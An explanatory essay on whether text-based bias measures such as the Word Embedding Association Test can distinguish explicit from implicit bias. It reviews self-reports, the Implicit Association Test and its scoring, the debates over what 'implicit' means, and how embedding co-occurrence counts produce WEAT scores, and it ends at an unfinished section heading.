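# Can text-based bias measures separate explicit from implicit bias?

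## Self-reports, response-time tests and word vectors

Psychologists measure a person's bias toward a social group mainly by asking the person, or by timing them on a sorting task and inferring an attitude from the speed of their responses. Since about 2016, computer scientists have also had a method that needs no participants. A program processes a large body of text and computes how closely the words for a group are associated with pleasant or unpleasant words.

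A hypothetical American woman encounters all three measures. On a survey, she reports liking White and Black people equally. A few minutes later, at a keyboard, she sorts faces and words faster when White faces share a key with pleasant words than when Black faces do. Her messages and reviews also end up in a collection of text. A researcher runs a program on that collection and finds that typically White names are more closely associated with pleasant words than typically Black names are.

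The split between her answer and her response times is common. In *The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, Morehouse and Banaji (2024) analysed the results of 3.3 million Americans who took the race test between 2007 and 2020 on the website of Project Implicit, a non-profit that lets anyone try such tests. On the survey question, 60 percent reported equal liking for both groups and 29 percent reported a preference for White people. On the timed test, 65 percent associated White people with "good" more strongly than they did Black people. If the same people completed both parts, at least 25 percent reported equal liking but showed this stronger association, because 60 and 65 add up to 125. Ratliff and Smith (2024) caution in *The Implicit Association Test* that visitors to the site chose to take part and do not represent the country. But the psychologist Jordan Axt, writing for SPSP, a society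 of social psychologists, gives similar figures for another sample, in which 62 percent reported no preference and 59 percent favoured White people on the implicit measure.

Explicit bias is a preference or belief about a group that a person reports when asked. Implicit bias is a preference or association that researchers infer from behaviour, usually response speed, rather than from self-report. Both definitions closely follow how each bias is measured. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) recommend this usage in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*. Psychologists disagree about what else the word "implicit" implies.

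### Asking people

A self-report is a survey question or rating scale on which people state their own attitude. Project Implicit's race question runs from −3, for a strong preference for African Americans, to +3, for a strong preference for White Americans. Another common format is the feeling thermometer. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, had students mark a drawing of a thermometer numbered from 0 (cold or unfavourable) to 99 (warm or favourable), once for each thing they rated. To measure a preference between two groups, a researcher subtracts one rating from the other. The difference is zero both for someone who gives each group 70 and for someone who gives each group 20, though the two people feel quite differently.

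The main advantage of self-reports is that their questions clearly concern the attitude being measured, but the answers may be inaccurate. People who know they hold a prejudice may deny it because they expect disapproval, a tendency psychologists call social desirability bias. Anonymity only partly solves this, because people also like to think well of themselves. Others may answer honestly and still be wrong. Morehouse and Banaji give this last possibility the most weight, arguing that decades of research show people have very limited access to the contents and workings of their own minds.

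If the woman sincerely believes she likes both groups equally, her answer still reflects what she endorses, which may well guide how she votes or whom she befriends. But a researcher who has only the ticked form cannot tell whether she is right about herself, mistaken or being polite.

### Timing people

Researchers who distrusted self-reports looked for a measure that did not depend on them. The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a sorting task that infers associations from how fast people respond when two categories share a key. Greenwald and colleagues introduced it in 1998 with a thought experiment. A person first says "hello" to every male face and male name, and "goodbye" to every female face and female name, which is easy. The rule for names is then reversed, so that male faces and female names both get "hello". Most people would have to slow down or make mistakes,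 because they already associate male faces with male names. The size of the slowdown measures the strength of that association.

The race IAT works the same way, with keys in place of greetings. The woman rests one finger on the E key and another on the I key. She sorts only faces, Black or White, for 20 trials, then only words for another 20, either pleasant ones like "love" and "joy" or unpleasant ones like "awful" and "failure". Next she sorts faces and words together, pressing E for a White face or a pleasant word and I for a Black face or an unpleasant word, for 20 practice trials and 40 more. She then practices sorting faces alone with the face keys switched, before doing 60 trials in which Black faces share the E key with pleasant words and White faces share the I key with unpleasant ones. The test takes five or ten minutes.

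Her only instruction is to sort each item correctly and quickly, and no one asks her which group she prefers. The computer records each response time in milliseconds. In the web version, a wrong key brings up a red X and the timer keeps running until she presses the right one, so mistakes count as slow responses. Half of the participants see the two pairings in the opposite order, because people tend to show a somewhat stronger association for whichever pairing comes first.

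The result is the D score, which Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, chose after comparing it with four other ways to score the same data. It is the difference in mean response time between the two pairings, divided by the person's standard deviation (a measure of how much her response times vary):

$$D = \frac{\text{mean time (Black + pleasant)} - \text{mean time (White + pleasant)}}{\text{standard deviation of all her times in both pairings}}$$

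Suppose the woman averages 700 milliseconds when White faces share a key with pleasant words and 850 when Black faces do, and that her standard deviation is 300. Then D = (850 − 700) / 300 = 0.5. With the subtraction in this order, a positive score means that she was faster with White and pleasant together, and a negative score means the reverse. These numbers are invented but plausible. In one analysis by Greenwald and colleagues of 1,904 visitors to an early IAT website, correct responses averaged 790 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 301.

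D scores range from −2 to 2. Morehouse and Banaji count scores within 0.15 of zero as little or no bias. The mean among the 3.3 million Americans in their sample was 0.29, so a score of 0.5 is well above average.

D divides by the standard deviation because slower people produce larger differences in means. Someone who takes twice as long as the woman over everything, with means of 1,400 and 1,700 milliseconds, has a gap of 300 instead of her 150. But the slower person's standard deviation is likely to be about twice as large too, and if it is 600, the score is 0.5, the same as hers. The 2003 study checked this on people who strongly supported George W. Bush or Al Gore in the 2000 presidential election. When the score was the plain difference in means, the slowest twentieth of respondents appeared to favour their own candidate about six times as strongly as the fastest twentieth. With D the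 ratio fell to about 1.4, so some effect of speed remained.

The woman's score of 0.5 is relative. It means that she pairs pleasant with White more readily than with Black, which could be true of somebody with warm associations to both groups or cold ones to both. A single score is also a noisy measure of any one person. When people take the same IAT twice, their two scores correlate on average at about 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues conclude that one score is not accurate enough to diagnose an individual. In one data set, the average of eight tests per person reached 0.89 on the same scale. The noise matters much less when comparing large groups because it mostly averages out.

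Morehouse and Banaji report a correlation of 0.30 between D scores and stated preferences on race, so people who admit to more bias tend to score higher, but the relationship is loose. The correlation depends heavily on the topic. In the 2003 study, under the older scoring method, it was only 0.11 for attitudes to young and old people but 0.69 for the choice between Bush and Gore. Perhaps people have little reason to hide whom they support in an election, or have thought about it more.

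### Turning words into vectors

Text-based measures rely on the fact that words with related meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. A program can use this without understanding the text, by recording which words occur near each word and how often.

A toy version uses only two neighbours, "vase" and "garden". Suppose "rose" occurs 8 times near "vase" and 6 times near "garden", which gives it the pair (8, 6). "Daisy" is a rarer word and gets (4, 3). "Wasp" never occurs near "vase" but occurs 5 times near "garden", so it gets (0, 5). Each pair is a vector, which one can draw as an arrow that goes across by the first number and up by the second. The arrows for "rose" and "daisy" point in the same direction, but the one for "rose" is twice as long. The arrow for "wasp" points straight up.

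A word embedding is a vector of this kind, a list of numbers standing for a word, learned from the words that occur near it. Real embeddings are longer. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post by one of the researchers who brought embeddings into the study of bias, describes each word as a point in a 300-dimensional space, where words of similar meaning lie close together. The learning procedure also compresses the raw counts, so no single number stands for a neighbour like "vase" any more. The best-known bias study used embeddings learned from 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of internet text.

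To compare two words, researchers usually take the cosine similarity of their vectors, a measure from −1 to 1 of how closely the two point the same way. *The SAME score* (2022), a paper on bias measures for embeddings, gives the standard formula:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert \, \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom line, the product of the two arrows' lengths, removes the effect of one word being more frequent than the other. For "rose" and "daisy", the sum is 8 × 4 + 6 × 3 = 50 and the lengths are 10 and 5, so the cosine is 50/50 = 1. For "rose" and "wasp", the cosine is 30/50 = 0.6. A value of 0 means the arrows are at right angles. Real embeddings, unlike raw counts, can also give negative values, which mean the arrows point in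 broadly opposite directions.

A single cosine is hard to interpret. Whether 0.6 is high depends on the cosines of other word pairs. Most words also have several meanings, which makes the number even harder to interpret. So researchers compare whole lists of words to see which lists are closer to each other.

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) adapts the IAT to word vectors and uses the same kinds of word lists. The IAT compares how fast people sort two groups together with pleasant and unpleasant words, while the WEAT compares how similar the vectors for the two groups are to the vectors for those words.

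Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced the test in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, a draft of the paper they published in *Science* the following year. They acknowledged that substituting vector similarity for reaction time assumes the two are analogous, because a shorter reaction time implies that two ideas are closer in meaning. The assumption is plausible and has some support from earlier psychological work, but the resemblance between the two procedures does not establish that both measure the same thing in people.

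The draft also notes that an IAT yields a score for each person, while an embedding comes from the pooled writing of a huge and uncontrolled crowd. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues compare the embedding result to an average over everyone who wrote the text, which doesn't show how one writer differs from another. The messages and reviews of the woman at the keyboard are a tiny part of that text. Her survey answer and her D score are measures of her individually, but the text score at best describes the population she belongs to.

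Even for a population, it is unclear what the score measures. As in a survey, people choose their words when they write and know that others may read them. But they don't keep track of which words appear near which names over years of sentences, and the program computes the score only from those patterns, added up across all writers. Where stated preferences and response times largely agree, as they did for Bush and Gore, a text score that matched one would also match the other, and nobody could tell which it was measuring. Race is more revealing because the two measures differ. Most of the people behind a text might report no preference while their response times imply one, and it is unclear which of these the text score would measure, if either.

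## What "implicit" means and whether response-time tests isolate it

Psychologists use "implicit" in at least four senses. An implicit bias can be one that people are unaware of, one that is automatic or hard to control, one that a researcher has measured without asking about it, or one that people have absorbed from the surrounding culture whether or not they agree with it. These senses often overlap, so they are easy to confuse, but a bias can be implicit in any one of them without being implicit in the others.

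### Four senses of the word

Many people use "implicit bias" to mean bias that a person doesn't know they have. *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures* (Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick, 2022) adopts this sense, counting a response as implicitly biased if someone's apparent social group affected it and the person responding is unaware of the effect. Suppose a manager spends an hour comparing a man and a woman for a job. Without noticing, she gives experience more weight when the man has more of it, and education more weight when he has more of that. Her bias is implicit in this sense even though she could easily correct it if someone pointed it out, nobody has measured it, and it may come from one bad experience with a colleague rather than from her culture.

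The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* entry traces the idea of automatic bias to cognitive psychology in the 1970s, when researchers distinguished controlled processing, which is voluntary and takes attention, from automatic processing, which takes almost none and is hard to suppress. Some psychologists now count a bias as implicit if it is unconscious, unintentional, efficient (needing little mental effort) or hard to control. For example, a man who had a frightening encounter with some teenagers years ago may still tense whenever a group of teenagers approaches. His reaction is automatic because he can't stop it, but he knows about it, will describe it if asked, and learned it from experience.

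Greenwald and colleagues prefer to use "implicit" to mean only that a measure is indirect. They think researchers can agree much more easily on which measures are indirect than on which responses are automatic. But this definition is very broad. It covers inferring a driver's politics from a bumper sticker, even though the driver chose the sticker on purpose and would willingly explain it. Gawronski and colleagues list 21 tests that psychologists conventionally describe as implicit, and object that the tests have little in common besides that label.

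Uhlmann, Poehlman and Nosek's *Automatic Associations* illustrates the cultural sense with people who don't enjoy soft drinks but have positive associations with Coca-Cola because they know it is popular. If one of these people can describe those associations when asked, without time pressure, the associations are neither unconscious nor hard to control, and the researcher has measured them directly.

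An IAT score is implicit in the sense of being indirect, because the test never asks for an opinion. Whether it is implicit in any other sense must be settled by evidence. *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research* names confusing measures with constructs (the unobserved quantities they are meant to capture) as the first sin. It also finds no clean division in the data between indirect tests that reflect automatic processes and direct tests that reflect controlled ones.

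### Predicting one's own score

If the IAT revealed biases that people could not know about, people would be bad at predicting their own scores. Hahn, Judd, Hirsh and Blair tested this in a series of studies in 2014, described by Gawronski and colleagues. Participants predicted how they would score on IATs about several social groups and then took the tests. The correlation between predicted and actual scores had a mean above 0.50 and a median of around 0.65. Participants were accurate whether or not they had taken an IAT before, and whether the researchers introduced it as a measure of true beliefs or of cultural associations. Their predictions about themselves were also more accurate than their predictions about people in general, which suggests that they were not just relying on a general idea of how people score.

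*Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, a study of people predicting their own scores on gender stereotypes, raises another possibility, that people might predict their scores from the attitudes they would have reported anyway. A correct prediction would then show only that the two measures agree. Predictions show awareness of something more only if they match scores better than ordinary self-reports do. They did in the 2014 studies, where participants' self-reports had only the usual small correlation with their scores. So a woman who reports liking White and Black people equally may also know that she will be faster when White faces share a key with pleasant words. Her score would be hard to control and measured indirectly, but she would be aware of it.

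Many people are nevertheless surprised by their results. Gawronski and colleagues attribute this to how the scores are labeled. Participants predicted their scores well but described them on a different scale from Project Implicit's, and no objective point separates a slight preference from a moderate one.

The weak correlation between IAT scores and self-reports is not good evidence of unawareness either, because noise in both measures and reluctance to admit prejudice reduce it. Gawronski and colleagues cite several studies in which the correlation was quite large among people with little motivation to control prejudiced reactions and close to zero among those with strong motivation. They conclude that people know about these biases and some are unwilling to report them. Another explanation is that people notice a gut reaction, sincerely reject it, and report what they believe on reflection.

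People might still know their associations without noticing when those associations affect their behaviour. But a 2019 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Kurdi and colleagues found that indirect tests predicted behaviour equally well whether or not people were aware of the bias in that behaviour. According to Gawronski and colleagues, very few studies check for awareness, so this result isn't conclusive.

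Automaticity has better support. Gawronski and colleagues call it uncontroversial that responses on these tests are unintentional and difficult to control. But *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* cites research in which people controlled or even faked their responses.

### One attitude or two

An automatic response can express the same attitude that a person reports when asked. If it does, the IAT and the survey question are two imperfect measures of the same attitude. Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, defended this view in *The Implicit Association Test at Age 21* (2019) and *The Implicit Association Test: A Method in Search of a Construct* (2021).

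Schimmack reanalysed studies in which the same people had completed several self-reports and several indirect tests. He used structural-equation modelling, which treats each score as the combined result of an unobserved factor, such as an attitude, and error. This allowed him to estimate how strongly the factors correlate without the error. A model with a single attitude fitted the data as well as or better than one with separate implicit and explicit attitudes.

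The basic arithmetic is simple. Error weakens the correlation between two measures:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{v_1 \times v_2}$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the valid shares of the variance in each measure, meaning the shares that come from the attitude it is meant to capture. Uhlmann and colleagues report an observed correlation of 0.31 between the race IAT and self-reports, from 732,881 people. Suppose that 80 percent of the variance in the self-reports is valid. If half the variance in IAT scores is valid too, the most that a test–retest correlation of 0.50 allows for a stable attitude, the true correlation is 0.31 / √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.49. Implicit and explicit attitudes would then be clearly distinct. But if only 20 percent of the variance in race IAT scores is valid, as Schimmack assumes, the true correlation is 0.31 / √(0.8 × 0.2), or about 0.78, which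 leaves much less room for a separate implicit attitude.

Much therefore depends on the part of the score that is stable but, on Schimmack's account, unrelated to attitudes. It might come from the task itself. For example, some people may find it harder than others to switch between sorting rules, and so get more extreme scores on any IAT. A shared effect of the task and a shared implicit attitude can look alike in the data, because both make scores on different versions of the IAT correlate. Whoever builds the model has to decide how much of that correlation to treat as error. On his blog, Replication Index, Schimmack tries both options on racial attitudes. When he assumed practically no shared error, the implicit and explicit factors correlated at 0.66, meaning they shared about 44 percent of their variance.

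The data came from Vianello and Bar-Anan, who replied in *Can the Implicit Association Test Measure Automatic Judgment?* that different modelling choices are better justified by theory and lead to different conclusions. In their model, implicit attitudes on both race and politics helped predict behaviour beyond what self-reports predicted. Schimmack (2021) answered in *Invalid Claims about the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* that his model was simpler and fitted better. He also found it odd that their model gave implicit political attitudes a separate role in predicting votes, since the implicit and explicit factors for politics correlated at 0.9.

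Schimmack also made a more direct argument that if the tests capture a separate construct, they should correlate more strongly with each other than with self-reports. This checks discriminant validity, which is evidence that a measure does not equally reflect something else. He found no such pattern in the correlations he tabulated, only one of which reached 0.5. By contrast, an earlier analysis by Nosek and Smyth favoured two distinct but related constructs.

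Kurdi, Ratliff and Cunningham defended the test on different grounds in *Can the Implicit Association Test Serve as a Valid Measure* (2021). They argued that an indirect test is useful because it captures responses people make without intention or control, even if it doesn't reveal a second attitude. Schimmack replied that researchers had spent decades presenting the IAT as a measure of something self-reports miss, and that if it doesn't measure that, self-reports are cheaper. His point about the history is fair, but it doesn't refute their position, because the attitude people report could still be worth observing when they have no time to edit their responses.

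For politics, a correlation of 0.9 leaves very little that could be separately implicit. The estimates for race are consistent with a partly separate factor, but its size depends on assumptions that the data neither confirm nor rule out.

### Reliability and behaviour

In *Anomalies in implicit attitudes research*, the philosopher Edouard Machery (2021) was pessimistic about the validity and reliability of indirect tests, their power to predict behaviour, and whether what they measure causes anything. Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva (2022) conceded much of this in *How should we think about implicit measures and their empirical "anomalies"?* They agree that the tests do not reveal unconscious attitudes and that there is no evidence of separate mental representations behind implicit and explicit responses, but they deny that this makes the tests useless. They think the findings are anomalies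 only for people who expected the tests to uncover a hidden, stable trait.

Scores from two sittings of the IAT correlate at only about 0.50, but Greenwald and colleagues report an average internal consistency (the agreement between different parts of the same test) of 0.80 across 257 studies. They interpret this to mean that about 80 percent of the variance in a score is systematic, but only 50 percent lasts from one sitting to the next. The other 30 percent reflects the occasion, such as what the person had just been thinking about. Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva expect this because they think responses depend on which associations are active at the time. They cite a study in which stability rose considerably when the test included a relevant context alongside the faces or words.

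Schimmack disputes how much the testing occasion affects IAT scores. He cites a study of more than 3,000 medical students who took the race IAT three times over six years. Scores from the first and last sessions correlated as highly as scores from adjacent sessions, and IAT scores matched self-reports from the same session only slightly better than self-reports from other years. He infers that most of the valid variance is stable and the rest is mainly noise.

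The meta-analyses all find a small positive relationship between indirect tests and behaviour. Incremental validity, or what a measure predicts beyond existing measures, matters more here. According to Schimmack, the 2019 meta-analysis implies that even a perfectly reliable IAT would explain about 2 percent of the variance in behaviour beyond self-reports (equivalent to a correlation of about 0.14), and a real IAT would explain less. Results also vary with the test. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* compared four tests on 250 outcomes in 10 domains. A version of the IAT that assesses one category at a time improved on predictions from self-reports nearly twice as often as the next best test, and no two tests led to the same conclusion in more than 75 percent of analyses.

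Defenders reply that an automatic response should mainly predict behaviour that people don't deliberate about, so averages across all behaviour are the wrong test. Uhlmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which some participants had to suppress their emotions, which left them less able to restrain themselves. Their automatic associations with candy then predicted how much they ate, and their intentions to eat healthily did not. In the control group, intentions determined how much people ate. In another study, an IAT for shyness predicted shy body language better than self-reports did.

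Meta-analyses that compare results across studies haven't confirmed this pattern. Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva argue that spontaneous behaviour is harder to measure because researchers often observe it only once, and point out that the pattern does appear in comparisons within single studies. The effects are small in any case. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Data from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias* notes the argument that small effects can still have meaningful consequences across a society, though other researchers contest this.

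Another meta-analysis, by Forscher and colleagues, found that when experiments changed people's scores on indirect tests, their behaviour did not change correspondingly. Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva respond that taking a test is itself behaviour, and that two behaviours can have a common cause without one causing the other. Coughing and fever often come from the same infection, but cough syrup doesn't reduce a fever. This response is reasonable, but it also means that a fall in IAT scores is poor evidence that whatever drives discrimination has changed.

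### Personal attitudes and cultural knowledge

An IAT score might also reflect the society around a person more than the person. Someone who thinks well of Black Americans still knows that many others have not, and has seen the same films and news reports as everyone else. Uhlmann and colleagues set out three readings of the associations involved:

- **Implicit attitude:** the associations are the person's own attitude, wherever they came from, because they are in memory and influence judgement and action.
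- **Culture as contaminant:** they are knowledge of what other people think, which has no bearing on how the person feels or acts and so spoils the measurement.
- **Culture as norms:** they are knowledge of what other people think, but people act on it, as they do on other social norms.

The associations predict both behaviour and self-reports to some extent, which they should not do if they were only a contaminant. The norms reading is harder to rule out. On that reading, IAT scores and self-reports should match best among people whose views are close to what they consider normal. Across 57 topics and more than 6,000 people, however, Nosek found a better match among those who saw their views as distinctive. Uhlmann and colleagues conclude that the attitude reading fits the evidence best, though they accept that reasonable people can disagree about the extent.

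Nosek and Hansen (2008) ran the largest direct test, reported in *The associations in our heads belong to us*, with 158 samples and a total N of 107,709. They asked people for their own preferences on topics ranging from race to Coke and Pepsi, and for the preferences of the average person or American society, which they treated as a measure of cultural knowledge. Among 142 students, race IAT scores correlated at 0.31 with the students' own attitudes and at 0.00 with their cultural knowledge. In an online sample of 218, the correlations were 0.37 and −0.09.

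The questions about culture seem to have worked. People in the online sample who thought society favoured White Americans more strongly also expected employers to do so (r = 0.51). Participants' own racial attitudes were unrelated to that expectation.

The last and largest study covered 95 topics and about 100,000 sessions. IAT scores correlated with people's own attitudes on every topic, with a median correlation of 0.36, while the median correlation with cultural knowledge was 0.04. Nosek and Hansen then used both to predict IAT scores in one model, to estimate the effect of cultural knowledge among people with similar attitudes. That estimate was 77 percent smaller than without the attitude measure, and trivial in size. Explicit attitudes accounted for nearly all of the link between cultural knowledge and IAT scores where there was one. Cultural knowledge and people's own attitudes may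 be related because people adopt what they believe is the common view, or assume that others feel as they do.

This is strong evidence against the idea that people get high scores because they think others are biased, but much weaker evidence against cultural influence in general. Nosek and Hansen distinguish cultural knowledge, which people can report, from cultural experience, which may have shaped them in ways they can't see. Correlations between individuals also miss any influence that is the same for everybody. If films and news reports added 0.2 to every American's D score, the average would rise by 0.2 but the correlations would stay the same. This matters for text-based scores because a large body of writing is closer to the culture people experience than to their opinions about what others think.

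Explicit attitudes don't explain most of the variation in IAT scores either. The correlation between the two is 0.36, which accounts for about 13 percent of the variance. Nosek and Hansen ask whether "the leftover stuff" is anything more than an effect of the method. They suspect it reflects accumulated experience that people can't access or don't consider relevant to their attitudes, but their data don't show this.

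Some of the disagreement is about what to call an attitude. In an experiment by Han, Olson and Fazio, adults learned that one unfamiliar object was good and another was bad, and then watched children who preferred the bad one. The adults dismissed the children's opinions, but their own IAT scores shifted towards the children's preference. Han and colleagues saw this as contamination by information that the adults had rejected. Nosek and Hansen see it as an implicit attitude. They think exposure is enough to create an association, and that rejecting it is a separate, deliberate step.

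An experiment on victimisation suggests that negative associations on the IAT may not reflect hostility. Uhlmann, Brescoll and Paluck repeatedly paired the name of a fictional group with words like "mistreated" and "oppressed". Participants then had more negative associations with the group on the IAT, but their self-reported attitudes stayed the same. A race IAT score could therefore partly reflect awareness that Black Americans have suffered injustice. Uhlmann and colleagues proposed counting such associations as bias if they lead people to treat the group worse, but knew of no research that had tested whether they do.

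### Averages over many people

The IAT is easier to defend as a measure of groups than of individuals, because a single person's score is so noisy. Cummins and Hussey (2025), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, estimated the uncertainty around individual scores by repeatedly resampling each person's responses. On the race IAT, a D score of 0.35, which Project Implicit labelled a moderate bias, had a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.68, so the true value could be anywhere from almost no bias to a strong one. Project Implicit has since changed the feedback on its website.

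Averages are far more precise than individual scores. The 218 people in Nosek and Hansen's online race sample had a mean score of 0.30 in favour of White Americans, with a standard deviation of 0.43. The standard error of that mean is 0.43 / √218, or about 0.03, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.36. Greenwald and colleagues consider the IAT's reliability adequate for comparing groups and for correlating scores with other measures. Of the six indirect tests that Cummins and Hussey compared, the IAT was the best at detecting a bias in an individual and at telling two individuals apart.

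*The IAT Is Dead, Long Live the IAT* extends this defence by arguing that many objections rely on a false comparison with intelligence tests or clinical diagnosis. Attitudes depend on context and have both personal and cultural sources, so a measure of them should vary with context and reflect both. The IAT can show researchers whether a population responds more readily to one pairing than another, including on topics where self-reports show little preference.

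But averaging only removes errors that differ at random from person to person. If a bathroom scale reads two kilograms too high, the average for a thousand people weighed on it will also be two kilograms too high. A mean IAT score likewise retains whatever the test picks up systematically, which may include explicit attitudes, automatic reactions, shared cultural experience and effects of the task.

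This limits the IAT's use as a benchmark for text. If a text score closely matches average IAT scores across many topics, what the two share could be explicit attitudes, since IAT scores correlated with those on all 95 of Nosek and Hansen's topics. To show that the text score captures more than explicit attitudes, a researcher would need agreement that remains after accounting for self-reports, and then a reason to think that the remainder is bias rather than a by-product of the sorting task.

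## What goes into a word-embedding association score

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) turns four lists of words into a single number. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) gave the formula that later studies adopted. The number depends on what people wrote, how often they used each word, and how the embedding program arranges its vectors.

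### The calculation

The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. It starts with the association of a single target word, w:

$$s(w, A, B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{a}) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{b})$$

If "rose" has an average cosine similarity of 0.25 with the pleasant words and 0.15 with the unpleasant ones, its association is 0.10. Suppose "daisy" scores 0.06, "wasp" −0.02 and "moth" 0.02. The flowers then average 0.08 and the insects 0, a difference of 0.08. To get the effect size, the test divides this difference by the standard deviation of all the target words' associations:

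$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x, A, B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y, A, B)}{\text{standard deviation}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w, A, B)}$$

The four associations have a mean of 0.04 and deviate from it by 0.06, 0.02, −0.06 and −0.02. The squares of these deviations add up to 0.008. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) specify the sample standard deviation in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*. Dividing the sum by three, one less than the number of words, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.052. The effect size is 0.08 / 0.052, or about 1.55.

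A permutation test then checks whether an arbitrary division of the same target words would produce an equally large difference. It uses sums instead of means: it adds up the associations of the words in X and subtracts the total for the words in Y. If $S$ is the result for the real sets, and $S_i$ is the result for the i-th way to divide the same words into two equal sets, the p-value is the share of divisions that beat the real one:

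$$p = \Pr_i\,[\,S_i > S\,]$$

The flowers and insects give 0.16 − 0 = 0.16. The four words can be divided in six ways, which give values of 0.16, 0.08, 0, 0, −0.08 and −0.16. None is higher than 0.16, but a random division would match it one time in six, so the example is far too small to be convincing. Several of the 2017 tests had eight words in each set, which allows 12,870 divisions.

The effect size can be large even when the difference in cosines is small. If all four associations were ten times smaller, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and d would still be 1.55. This standard deviation measures variation among words, whereas the one in the IAT's D score measures variation in one person's response times. As Caliskan and colleagues put it, the "subjects" are words, so a tiny p-value doesn't show how many people share an association.

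Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests with word lists from earlier research, and all ten results were in the expected direction. The test with flowers and insects gave an effect size of 1.50, compared with 1.35 for 32 people who took the IAT. The test with White and Black names gave 1.41, compared with 1.17 for 26 people. They warn that effect sizes from word embeddings and from people are not directly comparable.

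Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, repeated the ten tests and reported the average cosines behind each effect size. Three of them show how differently a large score can arise:

| Target sets (X vs Y) | X, pleasant | X, unpleasant | Y, pleasant | Y, unpleasant | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments vs weapons | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.53 |
| Young vs old people's names | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.21 |
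| White vs Black names | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 1.40 |

Weapons are closer to the unpleasant words, as expected. Old people's names are closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, but by a smaller margin than young people's names are. Black names have an average cosine of about zero with both lists, so most of the difference comes from White names being slightly closer to pleasant words. The 1.40 therefore doesn't show that the text links Black names with unpleasantness. Wolfe and colleagues suspect that the names occurred too rarely in the text for the program to learn much about them. Caliskan and colleagues had dropped some Black names because they were too rare.

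### Five sentences

The effect size leaves open what people wrote to produce it. Imagine a minority called the Marovians, and suppose that the list of unpleasant words includes "filth", "murder" and "poverty". Five sentences appear in the text:

- **A sincere slur:** "Marovians are filth."
- **A quotation:** "My neighbour says Marovians are filth."
- **A denial:** "Marovians are not filth."
- **A crime report:** "Police are investigating the murder of two Marovians."
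- **A census fact:** "A third of Marovians live in poverty."

GloVe, the program that produced the embeddings for the 2017 study, processes them in two steps. It first builds a table with a row and a column for every word. Each cell $X_{ij}$ holds a weighted count of how often word j occurs near word i, which in that study meant within a ten-word window. The program then sets the text aside and searches for vectors that fit the table:

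$$\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_j + b_i + c_j \approx \log X_{ij}$$

The vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ represents word i, $\mathbf{u}_j$ represents word j as a neighbour, and $b_i$ and $c_j$ are adjustments for each word. Everything the program learns about Marovians comes from these counts. All five sentences add to the count of "Marovians" near an unpleasant word, and the slur, the quotation and the denial add to the same cell.

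The co-occurrence table doesn't record who is speaking. It adds together the counts from every document, and the total can't be separated again, so researchers who want only certain speakers must select the text beforehand. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, wanted only the words of the people they were studying, so they deleted every tweet that carried the standard mark of a retweet or quotation. That would remove a retweeted slur but not a sentence in which the writer reports what a neighbour said. The table doesn't record sincerity either, since a joke or a line of dialogue in a novel produces the same counts as a sincere statement in the same words.

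Negation affects the table only slightly. The denial adds to the count of "not" near "Marovians" and near "filth", but "not" occurs near almost everything, and the table doesn't record that the word reversed the claim. A long article against the prejudice would add other neighbours, perhaps "myth" and "racist", which could easily move the vector for "Marovians" further towards unpleasant words.

The score also leaves out how long each writer took. A slur typed in a rage counts the same as one in a text revised for a week, so the calculation has no equivalent of the quick answers that the IAT requires.

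The crime report and the census fact express no attitude, and the Marovians in the crime report are the victims. The experiment that paired a fictional group with words like "oppressed" showed a similar weakness in the IAT. But embeddings also reflect many ordinary facts. Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how strongly the vectors for 50 occupations were associated with women and the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States. For names that both men and women have, the correlation with census figures was 0.84. An association between nurses and women could therefore come from prejudice about who should be a nurse or from accurate writing about a job held mostly by women.

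Errors in single sentences might matter little if most of the text on a subject leans one way. Brunet and colleagues tested this by estimating how much each article in 20 years of the *New York Times* contributed to a WEAT score that associated science with men and the arts with women. Of the 50 most influential articles, only two or three seemed unrelated to the theme. An article about the glass ceiling in astronomy and interviews with female doctors and scientists lowered the score, while obituaries of male scientists raised it.

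A text's meaning often affects the score, but usually through its topic. An obituary of a male astronomer raises the score whatever its writer thinks of women in science. The editors who chose whom to commemorate may have been biased, or most eminent astronomers of that generation may have been men. One events guide raised the score even though it mentioned a women-in-science group hosting an astronomy evening.

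### Words that never occur together

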